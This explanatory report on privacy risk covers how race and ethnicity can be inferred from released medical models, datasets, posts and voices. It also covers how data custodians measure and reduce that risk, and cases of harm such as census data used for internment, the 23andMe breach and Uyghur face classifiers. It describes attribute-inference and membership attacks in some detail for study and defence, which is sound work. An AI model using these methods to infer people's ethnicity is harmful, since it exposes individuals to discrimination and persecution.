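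Many developers now build medical models from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns images into representations for many uses, instead of training one from scratch. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used X-rays from 15,000 CheXpert patients to train probes on three foundation models: RAD-DINO, which specialises in radiology; BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text; and DINOv2, a general image model.

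| Model | Original purpose | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Finding disease | 0.80–0.86 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Recognising the same patient | 0.83–0.90 |
| Sutariya and Petersen | Finding disease | 0.64 |
| RAD-DINO | Describing X-rays | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 | Describing images of any kind | 0.76 |
| BiomedCLIP | Matching biomedical images with text | 0.68 |

All these figures are well below the 0.98 that networks reached when trained to recognise race, so a released model usually reveals less about race than the image itself. The large difference between the two disease detectors suggests that design choices matter, but the studies also used different patients and racial categories. DINOv2, which is not a medical model, did almost as well as RAD-DINO. As with the face photos, an attacker with labelled examples can separate racial groups using general-purpose features.

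*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports a similar result for mammograms. Three models trained to estimate breast density and then adapted to predict race reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a model trained to predict race from the start. It made no substantial difference whether a density model's training images came from women of different races. However, the adaptation also changed the models' inner layers, so some of the race information may have entered then.

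Earlier work compared groups without trying to predict anyone's race. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) examined a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outsiders could not download the model, but they could submit an X-ray and receive its representation. The researchers reduced the representations to the few directions in which they varied most, then compared men with women and each pair of racial groups. Ten of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, compared with four of twelve for an ordinary disease detector. A probe measures how accurately an attacker could classify one patient, which a significant difference between groups does not show.

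The tests can also give false positives or miss real signals. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit with 13 methods for detecting sex, age and race in representations, found that three of them always reported a detection on data with nothing to detect. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) found less evidence of race than of sex or age in a CT model, but 94% of its patients were White, so it could hardly have measured race well.

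*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) plotted a disease detector's representation and its final disease scores. Racial groups separated to some extent in the representation, but the plots of the scores showed no obvious pattern. A company that returns only a diagnosis may therefore reveal less about a patient's race than one that also returns the representation, although inspecting plots can't rule out a weak signal.

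### Predicting race and identifying a patient

An attacker who predicts from an unnamed X-ray that the patient is Black still does not know who the patient is. He learns something about a named person only if he can link the scan to that person through other information, such as a file name, a date or a second scan that carries a name. A network that recognises X-rays of the same patient could help him match the two scans.

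Predicted race can narrow the search for a person's scan. Suppose a hospital publishes 1,000 unnamed scans, 50 of them from Black patients, and an attacker is looking for the scan of one particular Black patient. The classifier in the earlier example, which finds 90% of Black patients and wrongly flags 5% of others, would leave about 93 scans to check, with a one in ten chance that the right scan was not among them.

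Askari and Golnari tested whether patients whose race, sex or age stood out clearly in a representation were easier to recognise as members of a training set. They trained sets of 200 small disease classifiers on the foundation models' representations, using a random half of the patients for each classifier. They then ran membership inference attacks on the classifiers. Across 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the correlation between the two was never larger than 0.035. The patients most at risk were those with many or rare medical findings, or with unusual images.

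The success of the membership attack depended heavily on the classifier. With RAD-DINO, the attack's AUC was 0.69 against a simple classifier and 0.91 against a larger one, though both detected disease about equally well. Training the larger classifier for only a sixth as long lowered the attack's AUC to 0.69. The researchers then removed the information about sex, race and age that a simple probe could detect in the representations. The probe's AUC for race fell from 0.80 to 0.54, but the membership attack on the larger classifier worked as well as before.

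Removing race from a hospital model's representations would therefore not hide who was in the training set, and hiding the training set would not prevent someone from predicting a patient's race from a scan. The experiment covers only small classifiers built on fixed representations, so the result may not hold when a hospital retrains the whole model.

### Clinical notes and vital signs

Hammaad Adam and colleagues reported in 2022 that models could also identify patients' self-reported race from clinical notes stripped of explicit references to race. Human experts could not do so accurately from the same notes.

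Vital signs also contain some information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* found that a model given only vital signs could distinguish Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.74, in a sample of 844 patients from each group. Age did not explain the result, because the AUC was 0.78 in a sample matched exactly on age. The model was far less accurate than those using chest X-rays, but an attacker would need only a few columns of numbers.

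### Posts, photographs and voices read by language models

Most of the attacks so far require an attacker to train a classifier on labelled examples. With a large language model, the attacker can simply paste in someone's posts and ask for the person's race or ethnicity. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues tested how well language models infer personal attributes from what people write online. The attributes included place of birth but not race. Birthplace is only a partial clue to ethnicity, since a person born in Mexico City is probably Hispanic but one born in San Antonio may or may not be.

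Suppose Dana writes online about planning her daughter's quinceañera, a fifteenth-birthday celebration common in Latin American families. A language model could infer that she is probably Hispanic. Most readers in Texas could too, but the model can process millions of posts for little money. The inference relies on general knowledge of who holds such parties, so the model could make it even if none of Dana's posts had been in the training set.

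Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, explain that models seldom refuse such requests because a question about an author's likely age or home town looks harmless, unlike a request for bomb-making instructions. In their tests, language models that anyone can download inferred attributes such as age, gender and location correctly about half the time. This average is hard to interpret because 50% accuracy is no better than chance for gender but would be impressive for home city.

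Yan and colleagues also developed a defence for people to use before they post. It rewrites the most revealing words and adds a short string of text that makes a model refuse to answer. Accuracy on the downloadable models fell below 5%. To find a suitable string, the defender needs to see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the researchers could only rewrite the text, so the model could still guess from the remaining clues.

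With photographs of faces, as with the quinceañera post, a model mainly makes it quick and easy to do what people can already do by looking. The EU bans some systems that infer race from biometric data partly because they can sort large numbers of people by appearance.

Voice recordings contain clues that a transcript loses. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could infer 12 attributes from audio. These included accent, age, health and occupation, but not race. Some recordings came from public collections such as Common Voice. Others were clips of characters in television dramas that first aired after September 2024, which the researchers chose so that models could not rely on having memorised the series.

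Audio models' long answers tended to contain invented details, so the researchers paired an audio model with a text-based language model. The language model generates short follow-up questions for the audio model about what it detects in the recording, then checks whether the answers support the language model's inference. The pair outperformed audio models alone by 9.8% to 40.7% and language models alone by 15.5% to 23.5%.

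An attacker could use a person's accent as a clue to ethnicity, but accent mostly reflects where a person learned to speak and who they learned from. A Korean American who grew up in Houston may sound like any other Texan. The television clips are an especially poor guide to this risk, because actors often put on an accent to signal a character's background. A model that matches the annotators' description of such a character may be responding to the put-on accent, and could do worse with people speaking in their own voices.

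## Testing and reducing the risk before release

The organisation that holds the data, often called the data custodian, can try to infer people's race from its own model or dataset before publishing it. Unlike an outside attacker, it has everyone's recorded race, so it can check each guess.

The custodian first decides what to assume about the attacker: which facts he already knows about each person, how many complete records he has, and whether he can download the model or only query it. It then guesses each person's race or ethnicity as accurately as it can from those facts and records alone. Finally, it runs the strongest attack it can find with the release added, and compares the two sets of guesses for the same people.

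If the attacker has names and addresses, the guesses made with the release and those made without it should both use them. Otherwise the custodian may blame the release for something BISG could have revealed without it. Francis and Wagner criticize the Census Bureau's test on these grounds, and add that an exact address is a better clue than a block number. For example, if the block to the west is mostly Black and the block to the east is mostly White, people on the west side of the middle block are more likely to be Black than people on the east side.

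### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, 300 of whom are American Indian. The table compares three ways of guessing who they are.

| Method | People flagged | Correct | PPV | Accuracy over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | none | 97.0% |
| Imputation without the release | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 96.7% |
| Attack with the release | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 97.4% |

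The custodian should measure the precision of the attacker's most confident guesses, because an attacker looking for American Indian patients can ignore everyone he is unsure about. The release raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, but it cuts the errors in the attacker's list of 50 people from 40 to five.

It should also check who the 45 patients are. If most of them live in mainly White neighbourhoods, imputation would have missed them, and only the release exposes them. *Position* (2026), a paper on privacy claims about synthetic data, cites evidence that risk is concentrated in rare or atypical records even when average risk looks low.

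*Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (Tapre, 2026) calculates how large an exposed group must be before an overall test detects it. Tapre, who develops a commercial synthetic data product, measured the share of training records that a membership attack recognises, after correcting for false alarms. If a release exposes every member of a group that makes up 3% of the data, and nobody else, that share is 3%, so a custodian who accepts anything up to 5% would approve the release. In experiments on bank and hospital data, a membership attack recognised every exposed record (741 in one dataset and 1,678 in the other), yet the releases passed the overall test at the 5% limit. Tapre defined the groups by outcome, not race, but the same arithmetic applies to racial groups.

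Testing each group separately solves this problem but requires many people in each group. Tapre calculates that, with a 5% limit, a group needs at least 152 members for a safe release to pass a membership test reliably. The attribute inference tests needed about 5,300 to 9,800 people inside the data and as many outside it, because an attacker often guesses common values correctly without any leak. A hospital with 300 American Indian patients could not run an attribute inference test for that group.

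Running many tests also produces false alarms. If a safe release has a 95% chance of passing each of 52 independent tests, it has about a 7% chance of passing them all. Tapre tried three designs for an automatic check, and none ever approved a safe release. A custodian should treat a group that is too small to test as untested, not as safe.

### Choosing the baseline

Testers can run the same attack on people whose records are not in the data, as Yeom's team did. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) instead compares the real model with a twin that has the same design and settings but was trained on separate records. If the attack consistently works better on the real model, that model has probably memorised something. Either comparison measures what people risk by contributing their records.

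Another baseline is imputation from data an attacker could plausibly obtain. Comparing against it measures what the release adds for that attacker, including any population patterns he did not already know.

Whether the Texas hospital network looks safe depends on the baseline. In Jayaraman and Evans's white-box tests, an attacker with 50 records of his own seemed to learn a lot from the network, but one with 5,000 seemed to learn nothing. Tests on differentially private versions of the network also showed almost no difference between patients inside and outside the training data. A custodian that reports only one of these comparisons can pick the one that gives the result it wants, so it should report the risk of contributing a record separately from the gain to an attacker with a stated amount of data.

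Francis and Wagner propose a stronger baseline. The custodian trains the best predictor it can on the original data, leaving out the person whose attribute it is trying to infer. They reason that a dataset cannot violate the privacy of someone who is not in it, so anything that other people's records reveal about that person is ordinary statistical inference. In their example, 98% of construction workers are men, so an attack that infers construction workers' sex with 98% accuracy reveals nothing about any particular worker, even though it would look alarming next to a baseline of 50%.

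Few real attackers have the original data, and Francis and Wagner do not intend their baseline to represent a real attacker. They want to stop custodians from withholding or distorting useful data because of inferences that harm nobody's privacy. But the baseline also ignores anything an attacker learns about the population from a release, even if it is new to them. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) likewise counts only what a release discloses about individuals. It recommends testing the model that generates synthetic data, not just one dataset, and repeating the test as attacks improve.

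Leaving a person out can require deleting more than one row. In Tapre's hospital data, almost a quarter of the patients had more than one stay, and all of a patient's stays must be removed together. If Dana's sister is also in the data, with the same address and insurer, the predictor may assign the sister's ethnicity to Dana. That would make the baseline too accurate and the release look safer than it is. Francis and Wagner recommend removing such linked records or using a predictor that does not fit individual records closely.

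### A score for precision and recall

A few reliable guesses are hard to compare with many poor ones. Francis and Wagner combine P, the share of guesses that are correct, with R, the share of people about whom the attacker makes a guess. They call R recall, a term that usually means the share of a group that an attacker finds. With their suggested settings, the score for any R above 0.0001 is

score = P × (1 − (log₁₀ R / −4)³).

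If the attacker guesses about everyone, the score equals P. Guessing about one person in 100 lowers it by an eighth, and guessing about one in 1,000 lowers it by 42%. The custodian calculates the score for the attack and the baseline, and then the loss of anonymity:

loss = (attack score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score).

The loss is the share of the attacker's uncertainty that the attack removes. A rise from 0.10 to 0.30 gives a loss of 0.22, while an equal rise from 0.75 to 0.95 gives 0.80, because the attacker had less uncertainty to begin with. Francis and Wagner consider a loss below 0.5 safe and one above 0.75 serious, and recommend a closer look at anything in between.

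In the invented hospital, each method flags 50 of 10,000 patients, so R is 0.005. On those 50 guesses alone, imputation scores 0.16 and the attack scores 0.73. The loss is 0.68, so the custodian should investigate. If the custodian had used overall accuracy, the loss would have been 0.21 and the release would have passed. When one value dominates, the researchers' software deals with this problem by removing people with that value until they make up half of those tested.

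Francis and Wagner compared their measure with the older approach, which ignores recall and runs the same attack on people outside the data. They lightly anonymised nine datasets by swapping 20% of the values in each column, then ran 8,883 attacks. In about a quarter of them, the new measure found a possible or serious risk where the older one found none. When they swapped 80% of the values, both measures rated every attack safe. Francis and Wagner call the older ratings wrong, but they judge this by their own measure, so the test shows only that the two measures often give different results.

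Francis and Wagner's threshold of 0.5 may also be too lenient for small groups. It allows an attack that guesses about one person in 1,000 and is right 96% of the time, when the baseline is right 20% of the time. They argue that few attackers would bother, but in a dataset of 100,000 people, 1,000 of them American Indian, such an attack could correctly identify 96 American Indian people, almost a tenth of the group. They acknowledge that they have no evidence on which to base a threshold, because they know of no malicious attack on anonymised data.

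### What each protection can stop

A released model or dataset can reveal a person's race through their own record or through population patterns, and it can reveal the racial makeup of the whole dataset. Most protections work well against only one of these three risks.

| Protection | A person's own record | Population patterns | Makeup of the dataset | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping race and its proxies | Hides the recorded race | Weakens them | Hides it partly | Less useful data, harder audits |
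| Coarsening and suppression | Often works | Little effect | Little effect | Less detail, mainly for small groups |
| Differentially private training | Works if ε is small | Little effect | Little effect | Lower accuracy, sometimes unevenly |
| Removing race from representations | No guarantee | Weakens them | No guarantee | Some accuracy, and a need for race labels |
| Attribute or distribution privacy | Not by itself | Not by itself | Works if its assumptions hold | Heavy noise or altered records |
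| Synthetic data | Depends on the generator | Little effect | Little effect | Rare groups may disappear |
| Queries or licences instead of open download | Limits attacks | Limits attacks | Limits attacks | Less outside scrutiny |

A model trained without people's race or ethnicity cannot have memorised it, but the other columns in the data still contain proxies for it. A data custodian can measure how much these proxies reveal by training a classifier to predict race or ethnicity from the columns it plans to publish. It could then remove the strongest proxies as well, but in hospital data these may include diagnosis, insurer and location, which researchers usually need.

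Deleting whole records can also fail. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) gives the example of a custodian who removes everyone with diabetes to hide how common it was. An attacker may still be able to estimate the prevalence from the ages of the people who remain.

Coarsening and suppression make it harder to single anyone out. Guidelines for the smallest group that a published figure may describe range from 3 to 30 people, according to Francis and Wagner. A minimum size doesn't hide people's ethnicity if everyone in the group shares it. If a table shows that all 30 patients in one age band and ZIP code are Hispanic, anyone who knows that Dana is among them can tell her ethnicity. The US Commerce Department's statistical agencies must now rely on coarsening and suppression because of the 2026 ban on adding noise.

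Removing race from a representation weakens population patterns, but an attacker can recover some of what the developers tried to hide, as the tests on face photos showed. A custodian should therefore test the representation with an attack designed to undo the censoring, as well as with a simple probe.

### Differentially private training

Differentially private training leaves population patterns in place, as the Texas networks showed. It also lowers accuracy, and Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2019 that it does so more for some groups than for others. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites a later suggestion that this happens mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for a non-private model. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, concludes that the effect depends heavily on context. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan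 and Cheung (2026) found that stronger privacy made generated faces worse for some underrepresented groups but not all, so a group's small share of the data can't be the only cause.

Some groups can also be more exposed to membership attacks than others. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) argues that ordinary fairness tests miss this, and proposes that the benefit each group gets from a model's predictions should be proportional to that group's exposure. A developer could meet that standard by giving an exposed group better predictions without reducing its exposure.

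Jin and colleagues propose a defence meant to limit what a single answer reveals about the person it concerns. Each time someone queries the model, the defence runs it on many slightly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer, so that similar inputs get the same result. On a face classifier, an attack that reconstructs typical training faces succeeded 73% of the time without the defence and 4% with it. With the defence at a weaker setting, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and the classifier was 98.4% accurate. Differentially private training gave similar protection only by lowering accuracy to 61.7%.

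The method works better for numbers such as body mass index than for race. Two body mass indexes can differ only slightly, but to hide Dana's ethnicity, the model would have to give the same answer when the whole entry changes from Hispanic to non-Hispanic. The method also requires more computing power for each query.

### Hiding the makeup of a dataset

A custodian may want to keep the racial makeup of its data secret. A company may not want to reveal which groups it recruits as customers, and a census can have political consequences. Lebanon has not held a national census since 1932 because the balance between its religious groups is politically sensitive.

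In *Attribute Privacy*, Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) distinguish two kinds of attribute privacy. Dataset attribute privacy hides a fact about the records, such as whether they include more White or Asian people. Distributional attribute privacy hides the makeup of the population the records came from. A hospital might want only the first if everyone already knows the makeup of its city.

Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, use a more general definition called distribution privacy. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two populations that an attacker should not be able to tell apart, for example one that is 45% Hispanic and one that is 55% Hispanic. For a release procedure M, a random dataset D and any set of results S,

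Pr[M(D) in S | D comes from θ₁] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) in S | D comes from θ₂] + δ,

and the same must hold with θ₁ and θ₂ exchanged. Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record, whereas this definition compares two whole populations.

The amount of noise needed therefore depends on how much the published figure would differ between the populations. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients would expect 120 cases of diabetes if 45% of its patients were Hispanic and 124 if 55% were. If the two distributions of possible counts differ only by this shift of 4, Laplace noise with scale 4/ε is enough. Publishing the number of Hispanic patients, expected to be 450 or 550, would need a scale of 100/ε. Ordinary differential privacy needs only 1/ε for either count.

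Chen and Ohrimenko tested the method on groups of 100 people from the Adult census data. An attacker saw five statistics about a group, including average age and the number of women, and had to guess whether 45% or 55% of the group earned more than $50,000. The attacker guessed correctly 75% of the time without protection and about half the time with noise at ε = 0.1. But even the lighter noise at ε = 0.2 produced a combined error that averaged between 70 and 177 across the five statistics, none of which would normally exceed 100. Treating all 100 people as a single record under differential privacy produced an error of about 7,400. The custodian must also model how the data would look under each possible makeup of the group, and the guarantee weakens if that model is wrong.

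For text, Wang and colleagues developed QuanText, which changes the mix of records instead of adding noise to statistics. It builds several alternative mixes of attributes such as topic and sentiment, then picks at random from those closest to the original. A language model rewrites each text to fit the chosen mix. The researchers tested QuanText on tweets and on conversations between patients and doctors. The information they tried to hide included the share of female patients but not race.

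Differentially private synthetic text left these shares exposed, because noise in individual records largely averages out over a dataset. Stronger QuanText settings raised the attacker's average error from about 1 to 10 percentage points and lowered a combined usefulness score from 0.85 to 0.77. That score doesn't capture every loss. The rewriting can turn a positive tweet negative or change a patient's diagnosis, so the data is poorly suited to studying whatever the custodian chose to hide.

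Hiding the makeup of a hospital's patients would not hide Dana's own entry, so the custodian would need differential privacy as well.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data protects individual records only if the generator does not copy them. Tapre tested several generators on bank data in which a small group made up 3% of the records. Four standard types, including a differentially private one, showed no exposure above the 5% limit. Tapre then kept the real records of the majority and replaced those of the small group with blends of two similar real records, made with a common technique called SMOTE. In each run, a membership attack identified 15% to 19% of the small group, but the release still passed the overall test.

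A generator can also protect a small group by leaving it out. TVAE, one of the four standard types, produced at most two records from the small group in each release of 4,521, when about 136 would have matched the group's share of the training data. If this happened to American Indian patients, the release would reveal little about them but would be useless to a tribal health agency.

### Queries and licences

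A custodian can let people query a model without letting them download it. In Jayaraman and Evans's experiments, this restriction would have removed most of the advantage that white-box attackers gained, because black-box access added little to what attackers could already infer by imputation.

Oksuz and colleagues stress that the protection depends on what the interface returns. In one study they review, researchers copied a network that recognises handwritten digits. They needed 1,000 queries to reach 95% accuracy when the interface returned only labels, but 10 when it returned gradients, which show how the output would change with each pixel. An attacker with a close copy of a hospital's model could try the white-box attack on the copy.

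A dataset's custodian can require users to accept a licence that forbids identifying anyone, as Texas does. A licence can cover every kind of inference, including those that adding noise cannot prevent, but it only deters people who fear being caught. Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to check a model for errors and bias.

### The conflict with fairness audits

To check whether a hospital's model misses gallbladder disease more often in Hispanic patients, an auditor needs to know which patients are Hispanic. If the custodian has deleted the ethnicity field, the auditor must impute it, and imputation errors can hide part of the difference, as they can when lenders' auditors use BISG. Zhang and colleagues note that attribute privacy is compatible with one definition of fairness, under which a model's predictions must be independent of race. Attribute privacy does not help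 with approaches that use race deliberately, such as affirmative action.

Privacy tests for this risk require data on people's race or ethnicity. A custodian that has never recorded its patients' race cannot check whether an attacker's guesses about it are right, or whether a release exposes one group more than another.

One compromise is to keep race in a separate file, run the audit inside the organisation and publish only the error rates, with random noise added. At ε = 1, the noise changes a count of errors by about 1 on average. That would shift the published error rate by about 0.1 percentage points for a group of 1,000 Hispanic patients, but by about 5 points for a group of 20 American Indian patients. Outsiders would also have to trust the organisation's account of its own model, unless it let an independent auditor see the file.

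## How an inferred race or ethnicity harms people

Suppose an attacker correctly guesses that Dana is Hispanic. She can lose a job or a home because of that guess only if someone obtains the label, links it to her or to the place where she lives, and acts on it. A letting agent could buy a list of likely Hispanic applicants and ignore everyone on it. A police force could use a map of Hispanic neighbourhoods to decide where to stop drivers, and stop Dana without ever learning her name. The label can also harm Dana even if nobody acts on it. She may lose sleep once she learns that a stranger has it, or leave the ethnicity box blank on her next hospital visit.

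In *Privacy Harms*, the law professors Citron and Solove (2022) sort such injuries into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. One act can cause several. The letting agent wastes Dana's time, may cost her money, and marks her as someone who doesn't deserve the flat. Citron and Solove count both that stigma and the lost opportunity as discrimination harm. Autonomy harms include losing control of one's data and giving up a lawful activity out of fear. Participants in *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), a study of people's privacy experiences, described harms that the seven types do not cover, such as a loss of psychological safety.

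Harm must also be measured against what would have happened without the release. If the letting agent would have rejected Dana after reading her surname, the list did her little extra damage. It therefore matters whether the person who caused the harm inferred race, looked it up in a record or stole it, and whether they could have done the same thing without the release.

### Discrimination in housing

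Facebook used to sort its American users into "ethnic affinity" groups based on the pages and posts they liked, without asking their race. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, bought a housing advertisement and excluded users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity from seeing it. Facebook approved it within minutes. Facebook never published the labels or showed advertisers who was in each group, but advertisers could still exclude a group by ticking a box.

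The reporters proved that a landlord could hide an advertisement for a flat from a racial group. They did not identify a family that missed a home as a result, and such a family would be hard to find because people don't know which advertisements they weren't shown. Citron and Solove describe the same difficulty in hiring, where an employer may pay a service to score candidates and the candidates the employer rejects cannot tell what information went into their scores.

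Airbnb's figures come closer to measuring harm. Airbnb found that hosts confirmed booking requests from guests perceived as Black less often than requests from guests perceived as White. The hosts inferred race themselves from a name and a photo, and Airbnb's own estimates of perceived race only revealed the difference.

People who want to discriminate can often do so without any data release. In 2021 Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, asked readers to compare the census reconstruction attack with BISG-style prediction from names and addresses. One reader worried that employers and landlords could use the predictions to screen applicants, but added that they can already do this from names alone with a fairly high success rate. That objection is weaker for a company with a million customers than for a landlord with ten applicants, because the company can't have staff read every name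 but can run a classifier over the whole list in an afternoon.

### Census counts and the internment of Japanese Americans

In 1942 the US government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. The Census Bureau helped by giving officials block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived, as the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer discovered in 2000. According to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, the data covered neighbourhoods in California, Arizona, Wyoming, Colorado, Utah, Idaho and Arkansas.

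These counts included no names and, as Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the bureau from 1998 to 2001, explains in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, "revealed no one's individual identity". But officials could see from them which blocks had many more Japanese Americans than others.

A family could not have escaped the inference from block to resident by leaving the census form blank, since their neighbours' answers would still have shown that Japanese Americans lived on the block. Differential privacy would not have protected them either, because noise large enough to hide one person's answer would hardly have changed the count for a block with 200 Japanese American residents. Harm of this kind is why some scholars distinguish privacy harm from privacy violation. Calo argues in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* that each can occur without the other.

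How much the counts contributed is uncertain, because officials could have found many of these neighbourhoods by other means. In a statement that Snopes reproduces, Seltzer and Anderson claim only that the tables helped officials carry out the removal faster, but they argue that this would be inexcusable even if the bureau had broken no confidentiality rule. The bureau apologised in 2000 for its role in sharing the counts, according to History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data*.

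In August 1943 the bureau also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of all Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. The Secret Service had asked for the list to help it investigate reported threats to President Roosevelt (Los Angeles Times, 2007). The bureau had no record of handing over names, and for years it was unclear whether it had. Anderson and Seltzer published proof in 2007, after searching the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled other agencies' requests for census data.

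This was legal at the time. Anderson and Seltzer explain that the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 explicitly suspended the census law's confidentiality provisions. The bureau had helped lobby Congress to pass the act. That suspension expired in 1947.

The Washington list involved no inference, because the bureau copied race, name and address from people's own forms. Under any definition, it revealed more about each person than a block count did. But the counts affected far more people, because the government was acting against everyone of Japanese ancestry on the West Coast and mostly needed to know where they lived.

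### Lists of 23andMe customers by ancestry

The genetic testing company 23andMe estimates what share of a customer's DNA comes from each of 47 populations. Between May and September 2023, someone logged in to customers' accounts with passwords stolen from other websites. The company counted about 14,600 successful logins, but the thief took data on 6.9 million people, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026).

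The difference comes from a feature called DNA Relatives, which let each participating customer see the profiles of 1,500 or more genetic relatives. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated the theft and concluded that the thief broke into the accounts of 611 British customers but obtained data on 155,592, nearly all of them through someone else's account (*23andMe penalty notice*, 2025). A profile could include a name, birth year, photograph, ancestry report and rough location.

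The thief stole ancestry estimates that 23andMe had already made, so they did not have to attack a model. The regulator also treated ethnic origin as something the thief could infer from the list of relatives. Ashkenazi Jews tend to share long stretches of identical DNA, so a customer who matches many Ashkenazi Jewish customers is probably Ashkenazi too, even if nothing else in the profile suggests it.

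Sellers of the data used ethnicity to market it. In an August 2023 post, a seller offered ten million records for $50 million, and sorting by location and ethnicity for an extra fee. In October, files appeared online with labels such as "Ashkenazi DNA Data of Celebrities" and "Chinese Ancestry". The digital rights group EFF describes claims of a million data points on people with Ashkenazi ancestry and data on 100,000 Chinese users. Ten days after the war in Gaza began, another seller advertised information on "all wealthy families serving Zionism".

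Statements that the ICO collected from British customers document psychological harm. One customer felt "extremely anxious" about their own and their family's safety. Another, whose account carried a Jewish identifier, feared that the data would let people target Jews at a time of rising antisemitic violence. The notice lists discrimination, stigma and extortion as possible consequences, but does not describe an attack on any customer.

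23andMe told the regulator that such harm was "highly improbable", since employers and insurers were unlikely to search criminal forums for customers' records. It also called claims of anxiety disingenuous, because these customers had agreed to share their profiles with thousands of strangers and the stolen data did not include street addresses. The company is right that distress is not the same as an attack, but its argument about sharing is poor. A customer who lets distant cousins see her ancestry has not agreed to appear on a list of Jewish customers that is offered for sale. The lack of a street address doesn't protect her much either, because a name, a birth year and a rough location are often enough to find it.

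Citron and Solove describe how publishing personal details can endanger a group that is already under threat. In the United States, anti-abortion activists published personal information about doctors who performed abortions. Some of the doctors were murdered, and others persuaded a court that they had reason to fear for their safety. The case involved neither inference nor race, but a violent group could use a list of people by ancestry in the same way.

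The ICO fined 23andMe £2.31 million. In July 2026, 42 attorneys general settled their claims against the bankrupt company for $18 million, and a separate class settlement for customers is worth $46.75 million, according to the Utah Attorney General. Bloomberg Government's *23andMe Clients Navigate Uncertain Future Two Years After Breach* reports that the class settlement the company proposed included extra payments for losses such as identity fraud and mental health treatment. These sums don't show how many people suffered such losses, because most of those eligible could claim for the exposure alone.

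### Wrong labels

A false guess can harm someone as much as a correct one. 23andMe said that the Ashkenazi list would include people with as little as 1% Jewish ancestry, or roughly one ancestor six or seven generations back. Many of them would not call themselves Jewish or even know of the connection, but an antisemite who bought the list would have no reason to check whether the people on it were Jewish.

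A wrong label can also deny people something meant for them. If a clinic used inferred ethnicity to decide whom to invite to a Spanish-language screening programme, it would miss many Hispanic patients with English surnames, including women who had taken a husband's name.

An inference can harm people even when it is wrong, though errors change who is harmed. If a firm refused service to the 100 Texas patients whom imputation ranked as most likely to be Hispanic, all 100, including those wrongly flagged, would lose the service because of a belief about their ethnicity.

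### Cameras that classify faces

In China, police have used face classifiers to look for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region. Human rights groups believe the government has detained more than a million Uyghurs in camps there, according to the BBC article *Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted*. China denies mistreating them.

A New York Times investigation in 2019 found that police in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had screened residents half a million times in a month to see whether they were Uyghurs. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019) quotes the newspaper's finding that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018. One department asked for cameras that could sort faces by "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes". *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached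 Ethical Standards*, by IPVM, which researches video surveillance, lists Huawei, Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision among the companies that offered Uyghur detection. IPVM found no evidence of similar products for Tibetan or Korean faces.

The Sanmenxia system stored its prediction in a field called "rec_uygur", and according to Gizmodo it flagged a face as Uyghur 2,834 times, in about 0.6% of the checks. If the software wrongly flagged just one in every 200 faces that were not Uyghur, about 2,500 of the flags would be errors. Nobody outside the police can work out from these figures what share of the flags were correct (the PPV). The figures also don't show what officers did after a flag, but a flag brought a person to police attention because software had classified their face as Uyghur.

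In this case, unusually, a learned model inferred ethnicity and a state could act on the result. But the police ran the model on their own cameras rather than extracting ethnicity from a model that someone else had released for another purpose.

### Published classifiers and the publishers' response

Academic researchers have built and published similar classifiers. For *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, a 2018 study in a Wiley-owned journal, researchers took more than 7,000 photographs of 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students at Dalian Minzu University, Coda Story reports. Using the most informative part of the face, a region around the eyes, nose and mouth, they identified a student's group with 78% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing.

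This would be a weak tool for police, because the students were all aged 18 to 22 and posed in good light, and because telling three minorities apart is a different task from finding a Uyghur in a mostly Han Chinese crowd. No evidence links the dataset to a police system or to the injury of a particular person. But the researchers wrote that face recognition had great potential in "border control, customs check, and public security", according to The Jakarta Post's *Aussie uni says Chinese Uyghur study breached ethics code* (2021).

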